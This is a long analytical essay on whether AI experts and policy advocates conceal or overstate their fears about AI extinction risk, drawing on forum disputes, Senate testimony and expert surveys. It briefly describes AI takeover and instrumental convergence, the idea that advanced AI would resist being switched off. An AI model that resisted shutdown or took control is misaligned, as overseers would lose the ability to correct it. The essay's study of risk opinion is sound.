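They also defined lying very broadly, to include hiding a belief in any way that predictably leads people to believe something false. Daniel Filan commented on the post that he takes iron supplements once a week and that people who meet him briefly will assume he doesn't. On the effective altruism forum, a reader compared supporters of scaling policies to someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it could pass. That person is dishonest only if she denies wanting $20. One of the two accusers answered such objections in a follow-up, *On lies and liars*, calling it disappointing that people defended themselves by saying that lies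 of omission are not lies.

In Kuran's terms, most of the alleged behaviour is silence or selective emphasis. It would become falsification if a supporter of scaling policies did not think continued development was acceptable but, fearing the reaction, let people believe he did. His motive could still be unselfish. Joe Collman largely accepted the word "lying" but objected to the charge that people lied "for personal gain", since someone may want influence to do good.

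### What the accused replied

In a comment on Leahy and Alfour's post, Christiano wrote that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He often said that the risk of catastrophe would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, so he expected coordination to require clearer evidence of danger.

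Christiano's estimate of the danger was public. Eric Neyman, who worked at ARC, described a truck that had been circling Parliament Square in London with a video of Christiano putting the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20% and the overall chance of doom at 50%. The campaign group Control AI had hired the truck to oppose responsible scaling policies. The group's director, Andrea Miotti, also worked at Conjecture, a fact the group's website still did not mention on 18 October. Leahy and Alfour were accusing Christiano of silence while a campaign directed by their colleague was broadcasting his estimate.

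Christiano had not called for an immediate stop. In the comments, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that he thought people had been fairly open about the risk, since Amodei had given a figure in public and the heads of the leading laboratories had signed the extinction statement. He noted that the post was mainly a demand that people say development should pause. The charge was therefore more about hidden preferences than hidden knowledge, and an expert can be frank about one while saying little about the other.

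Several people denied holding the belief at all. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who disclosed that he was friendly with many of the groups under attack, put the chance of doom at roughly 35%. But he thought that good scaling policies, if a regulator required them, could bring it below 5%, partly by forcing a stop if necessary. He also doubted that pausing only the growth of models would help much, because chips and algorithms would keep improving and companies could leap ahead once the pause ended. He thought a sufficient pause would mean mostly shutting down chip companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Someone with these views could sincerely consider AI terrifying and still prefer a scaling policy to the pause that campaigners wanted.

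Hubinger's answer partly supports the accusers. He wrote that if he had a magic button that would stop all AGI progress for 50 years, he would "absolutely press that button", but he thought a generic pause would be bad government policy. He compared this to climate change, saying that scientists had helped the cause by publicly calling it a real risk, but that pressing them to say that shrinking the economy would solve it had hurt the cause. A policymaker who read only Anthropic's scaling policy would never guess that a safety researcher there would press the button, but might have guessed it from Hubinger's essay on the subject, which, as another commenter pointed out, began by calling advocacy for a pause great.

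Seth Herd, another commenter, thought most serious safety people were in a similar position. In his view, they believed that humanity should shut everything down but could not, and that trying and failing might make extinction more likely, so they did not know what to advocate. If he is right, their hesitant public statements reflect real uncertainty about policy, which listeners may mistake for uncertainty about the danger.

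None of those who answered admitted to hiding a belief. This is weak evidence that they hid nothing, because people who had hidden a belief would probably have denied it too.

### Bioweapons in place of takeover

Eli Tyre agreed with almost all of Leahy and Alfour's post but not its framing, and he gave a more specific account. A few months earlier, he had talked to a number of people in or near AI policy while evaluating a grant. He thought many of them said only things they believed, but left out other beliefs that would sound strange enough to damage their credibility. His main example was the argument that advanced AI should be regulated because it could help someone build a biological weapon. He wrote that the people making this argument did fear such weapons, but he guessed that most of them were more worried about an AI takeover on a similar timescale. They stressed bioweapons because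 officials would find that danger easier to take seriously.

Tyre did not call this lying, but he would if someone asked them directly about takeover and they implied that the risk was lower than they believed. He suspected that many would do that, but admitted that he had no specific evidence. He noted that some of them would deny ranking takeover first.

OliviaJ, a policy worker who moved to Washington after about six months at Conjecture, has described doing something similar herself, which is better evidence than a guess about other people. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, published in November 2023, is a conversation about the accusation between her and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of the dispute took place. She admitted that she was often tempted to mention extinction only briefly, then turn to whatever was true and easier to connect to the policy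 she was recommending, usually misuse by terrorists or foreign adversaries. She thought that she and her colleagues were "systematically misleading people" about how worried they were, partly through their tone. A measured sentence about balancing innovation and safety may be accurate without conveying that the speaker thinks everybody might die.

Fear of disapproval was only part of her explanation. The argument that AI could take over takes a long time to explain, and meetings with congressional aides are short. An adviser who drops the subject for lack of time is not falsifying anything, but the aide learns no more than if she had dropped it out of fear.

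The substitution also affects which policies a legislator chooses. If she hears only about bioweapons, she might reasonably require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers. That would reduce the risk from bioweapons but do little about the danger her adviser fears most.

Tyre also described how established policy staff put pressure on newcomers. For example, enthusiastic young people might meet with congressional aides to argue for licensing AI companies, but get basic facts about Congress wrong. The aides politely dismiss them and remember the policy as foolish. When an experienced think tank proposes something similar six months later, it has to overcome that memory. People in Washington called this poisoning the well, and Tyre thought the effect was real. It made them wary of newcomers who lacked political tact, and he suspected, but did not know, that tact included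 not dwelling on scenarios that sound like science fiction. However, he met one person who wanted a new advocacy group not to coordinate its message with that person's own organisation.

The commenter simeon_c gave a similar report under Leahy and Alfour's post, recalling that on the eve of the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause, one of the most senior people in AI governance was saying that writing it was stupid and would make later policy work much harder. Habryka said in his dialogue with OliviaJ that for about five years governance people had usually been the loudest in urging others to talk less about extinction in public. He thought this changed after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a fraud in late 2022, discrediting effective altruism, which its founder had championed. People then stopped deferring to the movement's cautious consensus, and the public letters of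 2023 followed. He also offered a second explanation, that nobody would have listened before ChatGPT. The first explanation implies that the earlier silence was a mistake that kept the public ignorant for years, but under the second, speaking up would have achieved little.

Habryka had heard from many people that policy staff recruited fellow effective altruists into important positions and asked them to play down how well they knew one another. The policy worker in the dialogue said that a few people, none of them in Washington, had asked her to play down their friendship if anyone asked about it, so she would look disloyal if she told the truth. A journalist who consults several advisers with such ties may wrongly think their opinions are independent.

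### Jason Matheny's "I don't know"

The best-documented case in the dispute concerns a hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on 8 March 2023. The hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists three witnesses: Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government. Near the end, Senator Gary Peters mentioned catastrophic projections about AGI and asked about the risk. In Habryka's transcription of the video, which he described as slightly paraphrased, Matheny replied, "I don't know. I think it's a really difficult question." Matheny added that some measures, such as independent audits and tracking where large amounts of computing power go, made sense whether AGI was near or far.

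Habryka raised this in reply to Tyre. He said people often claimed that policy staff would be honest if asked directly, and in this case a senator had done so. He thought the answer misrepresented Matheny's beliefs, but he was unsure whether to call it a lie and said that colleagues regarded Matheny as one of the more open people in the field.

Viewers of the same video disagreed about what Peters had asked. Arthur Conmy heard the question trail off into how fast AI was moving and when the harder problems might arrive, to which "I don't know" is a natural answer. Ben Pace checked again and replied that Peters had used the word "apocalyptic", and that the other two witnesses had both responded to the point by more or less saying that nobody needed to think about it. Conmy then agreed that Matheny seemed to have deliberately avoided discussing the risk. Pace called this hiding rather than lying.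 Hubinger was disappointed by the answer but thought calling it a lie was a stretch.

All of them were guessing what Matheny believed. Habryka relied on his "best model" of Matheny's views, and Tyre reasoned from what he would have expected Matheny to believe. Neither cited anything Matheny had said in private. Matheny's answer could also have been sincere, since Hinton, who openly fears extinction, says nobody knows how to estimate the chance. The episode is therefore not firm evidence of a gap between what Matheny said publicly and what he believed.

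The exchange shows how much one evasive answer could matter. On Pace's account, Peters had just heard two experts dismiss the danger. If Matheny was worried, his reply hid the panel's only dissent, and a senator relying on social proof would have left thinking that none of the three saw cause for alarm.

### Nate Soares's case for speaking plainly

Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argued that people who worry about AI misjudge what officials are willing to hear. He described a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest of them suggested only that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including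 that superintelligence would wipe out humanity in a process that could start within three years.

If Soares remembers the evening correctly, the guests had been hiding their fear from someone who shared it, as people do in Kuran's account when each thinks he is alone. But Soares could not share the details, so nobody else can check the story. He also acknowledged an objection he sometimes heard, that such officials are probably just telling supporters what they want to hear. That objection could apply here, since the politician was at a table of people who feared AI.

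His second example was California's SB 1047. Soares had friends among its drafters and advised them to say openly that AI threatened extinction and to demand much stricter rules. They didn't, the legislature weakened the bill further, and the governor vetoed it. One drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder version might have passed, while Soares thought it had been too mild to make sense. Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were describing AI regulation as a gift to China or to established companies, and he thought this showed that politicians had not understood the bill as a response to a deadly threat. He reasoned that listeners suspected another motive because people who believed everyone was about to die would be unlikely to ask for annual reports. Soares acknowledged that the outcome fitted both explanations.

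His third piece of evidence was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Nearly everyone they reached through loose personal connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, also responded well.

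Soares explained how his evidence was filtered. Celebrities seldom answered unsolicited emails, and most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. He and Yudkowsky tried to record all their attempts in a table, but it "quickly devolved into chaos", so he could not give an overall success rate. The endorsements surprised the drafter of SB 1047, who was still not sure that the bill should have been bolder, because blunt talk that works in 2025 might have failed in 2023.

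The endorsements are decent evidence that a blunt message can win over prominent people. They are much weaker evidence about what AI experts hide, because the experts mostly declined to answer. Soares's most direct evidence of a gap between private and public views concerns politicians. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none had yet agreed to endorse it publicly. Private praise is easy to give, though, and a person can admire a book without believing the claim in its title.

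In a footnote to the LessWrong copy of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares explains that courage means naming the real problem plainly, and that a person can do this politely, without pretending to be certain, and invite disagreement. The discussion below the post contains examples of evasive sentences, each with a note about who is speaking. In one, a speaker whose pressing fear is superintelligence says everybody can agree that it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons. The same sentence would be candid from someone who fears terrorists most, so a reader who has only the sentence cannot tell whether it is evasive.

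### What plain speaking can cost

People in Washington assert that candour damages credibility with more confidence than the evidence supports. The policy worker in the *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* dialogue had heard second-hand of at least one person whose congressional office took them less seriously after they raised extinction. Other staffers had told her that the subject would be poorly received, but gave no examples. Tyre also knew second-hand of one such case, which may be the same one.

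Such stories are hard to interpret because an official who loses respect for an adviser rarely tells her so. She may miss a real penalty or imagine one. Scientists in Alabrese and colleagues' survey, for example, expected to lose more credibility by stating political opinions than they actually would have. People who never speak plainly can't find out whether their fears are justified.

Another harm comes when the predicted disaster doesn't happen. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 50% chance that a forecaster is right about AI and a 50% chance that there is no danger at all. If she tells him that the chance of catastrophe within ten years is 10%, and the ten years pass quietly, he should still give her theory a 47% chance of being right, because she had said that a quiet decade was the most likely outcome. If she had said 90%, he should give it only 9%.

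| Chance of catastrophe she announced | His confidence in her theory after ten quiet years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |

The warning about crying wolf applies much more strongly to an exaggerated forecast than to a moderate one stated bluntly. It also applies to people who sincerely consider catastrophe nearly certain and soon. But many listeners will not distinguish moderate forecasts from extreme ones. They will remember that somebody predicted the end of the world and that it didn't come, which gives even the careful forecaster some reason to hold back.

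Understating the risk can also make a warning sound like an argument people have learned to ignore. One reader who replied to Soares's essay pointed out that people constantly hear that they should worry about some tiny chance because the consequences would be enormous, and that they protect themselves by dismissing all such claims. The reader cited critics who believed that effective altruists cared about AI because of this very argument. An expert who privately puts the risk at 30% but says "even if the chance is very small" to sound moderate may seem less credible than if she had said 30%.

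### Pressure to sound alarmed

Most of these witnesses fear AI and were complaining about people who sounded too calm, so their testimony tends to reveal pressure in only one direction. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made the opposite complaint in her 2019 essay *The AI timelines scam*. She argued that people in and around AI had financial and social incentives to claim that AGI was near, whether or not the evidence supported it. A short timeline makes a research group's work look urgent to donors. She published the essay well before ChatGPT, and rapid progress since then has made short timelines look more reasonable. This does not show that the incentives she described were imaginary, because people can have bad reasons for a forecast that turns out to be accurate.

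Leahy and Gabe also applied pressure, telling readers who knew anyone privately in favour of a stop to make that person say so publicly and unequivocally, and warning that many would fumble. After that, a researcher who was undecided about a stop had a reason to endorse one, if only to avoid being called a liar. Hubinger replied to the post that he would press the button. He may well have been sincere, and he objected to making everyone say such things in public, but he was writing on a forum that rewarded alarm. In the argument over Soares's essay, one reader went further and asked people to stigmatise those who work in the AGI industry.

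Sceptics may also be easy to overlook in such a group. In the LessWrong discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a participant wrote that hardly anyone who had studied the subject thought the chance of disaster was really small. Others corrected this. One recalled that Quintin Pope, a researcher who had since left the site, put it at around 1%, and another had met educated sceptics who put it no higher than that. Elsewhere in the thread, people argued over estimates from about 25% to more than 90%. A student who learned about AI risk there could easily conclude that 25% was the optimistic end of expert opinion. This can happen without anyone falsifying anything, because sceptics can drift away.

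First-hand admissions of overstatement are rare. In another LessWrong discussion, a participant who feared AI wrote that advocates had distorted their beliefs about how much a moratorium matters compared with deciding what values a superintelligence should have. This is the opposite of the bioweapons case, since the participant thought advocates had stressed the moratorium, which united people, over the question of values, which divided them. Another participant warned that campaigning tempts people to exaggerate or lie to gain political power, but this was a prediction about advocates in general and came without examples.

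### Accusations and resignations in 2026

The 2023 dispute has continued with some of the same arguments. In 2026 MIRI's Rob Bensinger accused Amodei and people around Open Philanthropy, long a leading funder of AI safety research, of playing down their worries to avoid looking alarmist. The blogger Scott Alexander answered that they had repeatedly said alarming things. Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy, had written on his blog that the chance of doom was 50%, and Amodei had spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Alexander also said he often heard from people who had been put off the subject by MIRI and took it seriously only after reading something gentler.

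A third participant, who talked regularly to the Open Philanthropy staff in question, had never felt any pressure from them to play down the danger, and suspected that Bensinger had spent less than 40 hours in total talking to them about it. This participant did agree that some other effective altruists were shy or evasive about their beliefs. The participant disagreed with both men about Amodei, and thought he sincerely put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5%. That can be consistent with his public figure of 25%, which includes other ways things could go badly. But if people who follow Amodei this closely cannot agree on what he privately believes, their claims that his public statements match or misrepresent it deserve little weight.

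Former staff of an AI company are better placed to know what its people hold back, because they have heard its private conversations. Jacob Coxon alleged in September 2026 that senior people sound calmer in the press than in private. He was describing what he had witnessed, whereas Habryka was guessing about Matheny. Leike also had inside knowledge when he criticised OpenAI's priorities in 2024, although he did not accuse anyone of hiding a belief.

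Resignation statements are a poor guide to how common a view is, however. Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 researchers think its leaders understate the danger, and that five of them resign and say so. The 900 who disagree have no reason to resign, and a researcher who leaves because his colleagues seem too alarmed has a less newsworthy story. Outsiders then see five statements that all express the same view, and they would see the same five if 30 researchers held it, or 700. Such statements can establish that something happened if they include who said what and others confirm it, but Coxon's did not include that detail.

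At least one employee has been able to state an extreme fear under his own name and keep his job. Hubinger wrote about his magic button while working at Anthropic in 2023, and he was still there in 2026 when he publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He worked on safety at a company whose chief executive also warns about AI, so his experience is a poor guide to what a product engineer could say, or anyone at a company whose leaders dismiss the danger.

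## Anonymous surveys of AI experts

Only a few insiders have described what AI researchers hold back, and most of them had already taken a side. Anonymous surveys reach thousands of researchers whom nobody quotes, and they can be used to test for falsification. If experts soften or exaggerate their views in public, their anonymous answers should differ in a consistent direction from what they say under their own names.

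Most surveys supply only the anonymous half of that comparison, because pollsters rarely put the same question to the same people in public. The public half has to come from interviews, open letters and testimony, where people volunteer or reporters pick them, and they seldom answer in the pollster's terms. If 40% of anonymous respondents called the danger serious but only 10% of researchers quoted in newspapers did, either fear or the reporters' choice of whom to interview might explain the difference.

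### What researchers answer about extinction

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has questioned authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. In the first round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, with human extinction as the example.

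*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (January 2024) reports a survey for which AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 researchers in October 2023. About 15% took part, and the final sample was 2,778 people. Each saw one of three similar questions. The general version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. The second version limited this to the next 100 years, and the median was also 5%. The third limited it to catastrophes caused by human inability to control AI, and the median was 10%. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

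The 10% is odd because the narrower question drew the higher number. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe of that kind can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind. No respondent contradicted themselves, because different people answered each version.

The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues) also reports that some respondents who expected AI to turn out well on balance still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. This matters for the test because such a person can be optimistic in public and write 5% on a questionnaire without misrepresenting anything.

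AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but published it, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, only in September 2026, so the answers predate the break-ins and resignations of summer 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 2,052 of 19,874 invited researchers replied (10%), and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. Across the three versions of the extinction question, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

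The median answer to the general question doubled in a year, from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more rises from slightly under half to slightly over half, even if few people have changed their minds.

Respondents disagreed about the pace of AI development. When asked which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. A much larger share, 72%, supported more safety research, compared with 47% in 2016. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a separate survey of machine-learning researchers, found 68% support.

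### The argument over what to ask

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that the extinction question is a poor one. They object that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. They think it also hides how uncertain and varied opinions are, and gives respondents no way to frame the danger differently. They add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

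In the summer of 2024 they asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%. Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, and they call this result a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks.

The 3.4% depends partly on how they drew the categories. Another 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, and 1.0% concerned human disempowerment, which AI Impacts' question includes. The three add up to 8.4%, but the true total may be lower, because one answer could fall into up to three categories and some alignment worries concerned ordinary decisions rather than catastrophe.

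Even 3.4% would be consistent with AI Impacts' findings, because a researcher can see a 10% chance of catastrophe some day and still worry most about fake videos at the next election. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends asking for probabilities. She argues that policymakers already rely on guesses about the future, and that people used to claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. She concedes that the forecasts are unreliable, and that it is unclear how respondents divide the probability between literal extinction and other terrible outcomes.

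According to O'Donovan and colleagues, a 2025 survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) aimed to find out where members thought the public debate misrepresented their field. Seventy-six per cent thought it unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce AGI, and 77% prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. If readers had gathered from company executives that most experts expected scaling to succeed, they had been misled by the public record into expecting AGI too soon. Opinion may have changed since then. In October 2026 the trade outlet Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers a similar question, and 52.4% said that AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

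*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), the remaining survey that bears directly on risk, asked 111 AI experts about safety arguments and how well they knew them. The table shows how much experts' apparent concern depends on the question.

| What respondents considered | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Field, 2025 | 78% agreed |
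| The chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | AI Impacts, December 2024 | 51% gave at least 10% |
| A powerful AI with badly set goals, within 30 years | AI Impacts, December 2024 | 46% called it a substantial or extreme concern |
| Self-improving AI as a major risk to humanity within five years | Cybernews, October 2026 | 30% called it very plausible |
| Whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits | O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 9% said yes |
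| Their single greatest worry about AI | O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 3.4% named existential risk |

Changing the sample can matter as much. Pew Research Center found that 56% of the American AI experts it surveyed were optimistic about AI's long-term effects, while *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports 33% among the practitioners it surveyed. This difference of 23 percentage points is far larger than the shift one would expect from social pressure as mild as that in Braghieri's student experiments. Anyone who compares an anonymous survey with differently worded public statements from other people could easily mistake such a difference for falsification.

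The answer format may affect estimates most. Karger and colleagues (2023), whom AI Impacts cites, gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to state the risk of extinction as "1 in X". The participants' estimates were nearly a million times lower than with the usual wording. A reduction that large would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million. Grace replies that she knows of only one such result and that a researcher who meant a tiny chance would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. Her respondents who had thought hard about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher figures, and they would be expected to notice if they were inflating a tiny number.

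### Who answers and who doesn't

AI Impacts' 1,580 respondents in 2024 were about 8% of the people it invited, and 51% of the respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 4%, if every non-respondent would have given less than 10%, to about 96%, if every non-respondent would have given 10% or more. Applying the 51% figure to everyone invited therefore assumes that non-respondents would have answered roughly as respondents did.

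Self-selection can distort answers badly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard event on the subject, where the audience answered a version of AI Impacts' general question beforehand. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, three times that of the researchers in 2023. The wording and date differed a little, but most of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend.

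To limit self-selection, AI Impacts writes to each author individually, describes the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and pays about $50. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the last page, so few people can have quit over the questions on extinction. Only about 10% of respondents said they had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median estimate was still 5% among those who had thought about such effects only a little or very little, so the result did not come from respondents already preoccupied with AI risk.

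Some bias remains, and it doesn't all push the results in the same direction. Women were about a third less likely to take part and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to take part, but gave higher estimates of catastrophe. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined say why. Only 12 did, and two of them gave reasons that included not wanting to contribute to advocacy for slowing AI or draw attention away from present problems. If a tenth of all non-respondents stayed away for such reasons and would all have answered below 10%, and the rest resemble the respondents, the share answering 10% or more would fall only from 51% to about 46%.

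O'Donovan and colleagues had a lower response rate. They emailed 99,516 authors and report a rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed 4,260 responses, 4.3% of those invited. AI Impacts makes this criticism while defending its own survey against theirs, so neither side is neutral, though the arithmetic is easy to check.

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces Coxon's charge that executives and senior researchers at AI companies sound calmer in the press than in private. Neither survey reaches many of these people. AI Impacts finds its sample through published papers, and the companies building the most advanced models publish less and less, so it probably under-represents their staff. In O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and a survey made up mostly of academics can't test Coxon's charge.

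### Anonymous answers beside public positions

The closest match between anonymous answers and named positions comes from 2023. The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement in May, and AI Impacts sent its survey to 20,000 researchers five months later.

If the researchers who ignored the survey resemble those who answered, between 7,560 and 10,280 of the 20,000 would have given at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. More than 350 AI experts and public figures signed the statement, according to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024). Some were not AI researchers, but even if 350 signers all belonged to the surveyed group, fewer than one in twenty of the worried researchers would have signed. Non-response can't explain a gap this wide. Even if every researcher who ignored the survey would have given less than 10%, the roughly 1,050 respondents who gave 10%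 or more would still outnumber those 350 signers three to one.

The comparison also relies on two doubtful assumptions, that everyone had the chance to sign and that a person who believed in a 10% risk would have signed. Many of the 20,000 may not have heard of the statement before it was in the news. The statement names no probability, so a researcher who put the risk at 1% could have signed it. Another who put the risk at 20% might not have signed because they dislike petitions. Most people with an opinion on a public question never announce it. If only 5% of researchers ever took a public position on AI's dangers, regardless of their views, about 380 of the 7,560 worried ones would have spoken publicly even without any social pressure.

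The gap shows that many people are silent, which isn't the same as falsifying their views. Falsification would mean that some of those who answer 10% in a survey tell the public that the danger is negligible. Public reassurance alone can't identify them either. In the 2024 survey, 49% gave less than 10%. That would be about 9,700 researchers if everyone invited had answered in the same proportions, so hundreds could call the danger remote in public and mean it.

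Researchers who have published an estimate give the opposite impression. Hinton, Hubinger, Christiano and Greenblatt have all named figures of 10% or more. So has Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who called his own estimate of at least 10% "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance at about half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. With LeCun as the only unworried researcher, the ratio of worried to unworried is six to one, compared with about one to one among anonymous respondents. If this difference came only from who chooses to speak publicly, worried researchers would have to be nearly six times as likely as the others to publish a number.

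Seven prominent people aren't a representative sample, and people who think the idea is silly seldom put a number on it. Still, the direction is plausible. Irving and Nanda gave their estimates in a series of filmed interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that had released 12 of 22 recordings. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety teams are over-represented. A viewer who took the 12 as typical of AI company staff would commit selection neglect, even if all of them spoke candidly.

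Many company employees have spoken about AI risk under their own names, but there is almost no anonymous survey data to compare with their statements. Information Age's *'Superhuman' AI agents are actively stealing your data* put the number of people behind "Pacing the Frontier" at over 1,250, but no survey of staff at the same companies measures how many of their colleagues agree. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, said that "many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone", in a post quoted in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The AI Impacts surveys make his claim plausible for researchers in general, but they can't show whether it is more or less true inside the companies.

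### Hidden views and views never formed

A researcher who gives a low estimate anonymously may have studied the arguments and rejected them, or may never have come across them. Field's survey is the best evidence that such unfamiliarity is common. Only 21% of the experts he surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. This prediction is one of the main reasons people give for expecting AI to resist human control. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts.

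If those experts sound calm in public, they probably aren't hiding anything. In the terms of Galindo-Silva's model, their judgement is unformed rather than suppressed, and hearing the arguments would change their answers more than a guarantee of anonymity would.

Field's figures also imply that much of the concern has little basis. Seventy-eight per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 79% had never heard of instrumental convergence, so at least 57% belong to both groups. They may have other grounds for concern, such as bioweapons, or know the idea under another name. But some have probably adopted the concern from respected colleagues without learning the argument, which would make it a soft belief.

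The link between familiarity and concern doesn't show which causes which. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to look for the arguments. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises Field as finding two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Someone in the first camp has little reason to study how an agent would behave. With 111 respondents, the survey is also too small to show how common either camp is.

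AI Impacts' results seem to conflict with Field's, since its respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else. But a respondent who says "I can't remember thinking about this" and answers 5% probably made up the number on the spot, so her answer doesn't show that she had been hiding this fear from her colleagues. Some of the apparent gap between anonymous worry and public silence may therefore consist of estimates that respondents formed only when asked.

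An experiment could help distinguish researchers who hide their alarm about AI from those who have no settled view. Each participant would be randomly assigned to answer by name or anonymously, and would estimate the risk before and after reading an argument. Researchers who hide their alarm should give higher estimates when they are sure of anonymity, and reading an argument they already know should change those estimates little. Those with no settled view should answer much the same with or without their names, but may change their estimates a lot, in either direction, after reading a good argument.

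### Why an anonymous answer may still be shaded

AI Impacts' survey is confidential rather than strictly anonymous. AI Impacts invites people individually and pays them, and Grace writes that she usually recognises a very small fraction of the names. A cautious employee might give a safer answer than they would anonymously. But they could also ignore the email, so the lack of strict anonymity is more likely to affect who answers than what they say.

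Anonymous respondents can also misstate their views to influence news coverage. The 2016 survey became one of the most discussed papers of 2017, so researchers who know the series can expect newspapers to report the results. Someone who wants regulation has a reason to write 30% when he believes 10%, and someone who fears regulation has a reason to write 1%. One exaggerated answer among 1,500 would barely move the median, but many in the same direction would move it more. The two people who declined to take part because of how others might use the results show that at least a few researchers consider the survey's effects when deciding how to respond.

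Other motives shape the belief itself. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the extinction scenarios "sci-fi" and said they help the companies recruit a certain kind of person, according to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). If he is right, people who find the danger exciting join these companies and sincerely report it, whether or not they are anonymous. People who would find their work hard to justify if it were dangerous may just as sincerely report little danger. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. An anonymous survey would accurately record both kinds of motivated belief, and people's private answers would match their public ones.

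An anonymous survey can still let experts influence each other. In a study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, 272 experts anonymously rated 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds and saw each other's reasoning between rounds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they gave 18 of the 24 a greater than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Their definition of catastrophe included losses of more than $100 billion, so this isn't comparable with the extinction figures. Anonymity protected the experts from disapproval, but social proof could still sway them once they saw the others' reasoning, so they may have sincerely given final-round answers that they largely took from others.

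None of the figures above comes from a question about whether researchers hold back their views on AI. One could ask that directly, as Alabrese and colleagues asked other scientists about their political views, but people who hide an opinion may also hide that they hide it. Social scientists use a technique called a list experiment for such cases. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and say only how many are true of them. The other half do the same with a sensitive statement added, such as "I have publicly described the risk from AI as smaller than I believe it is." If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.1, about 10% have done it, and nobody can tell which ones. Another group could see the sensitive statement with "larger" in place of "smaller", to test equally for exaggeration.

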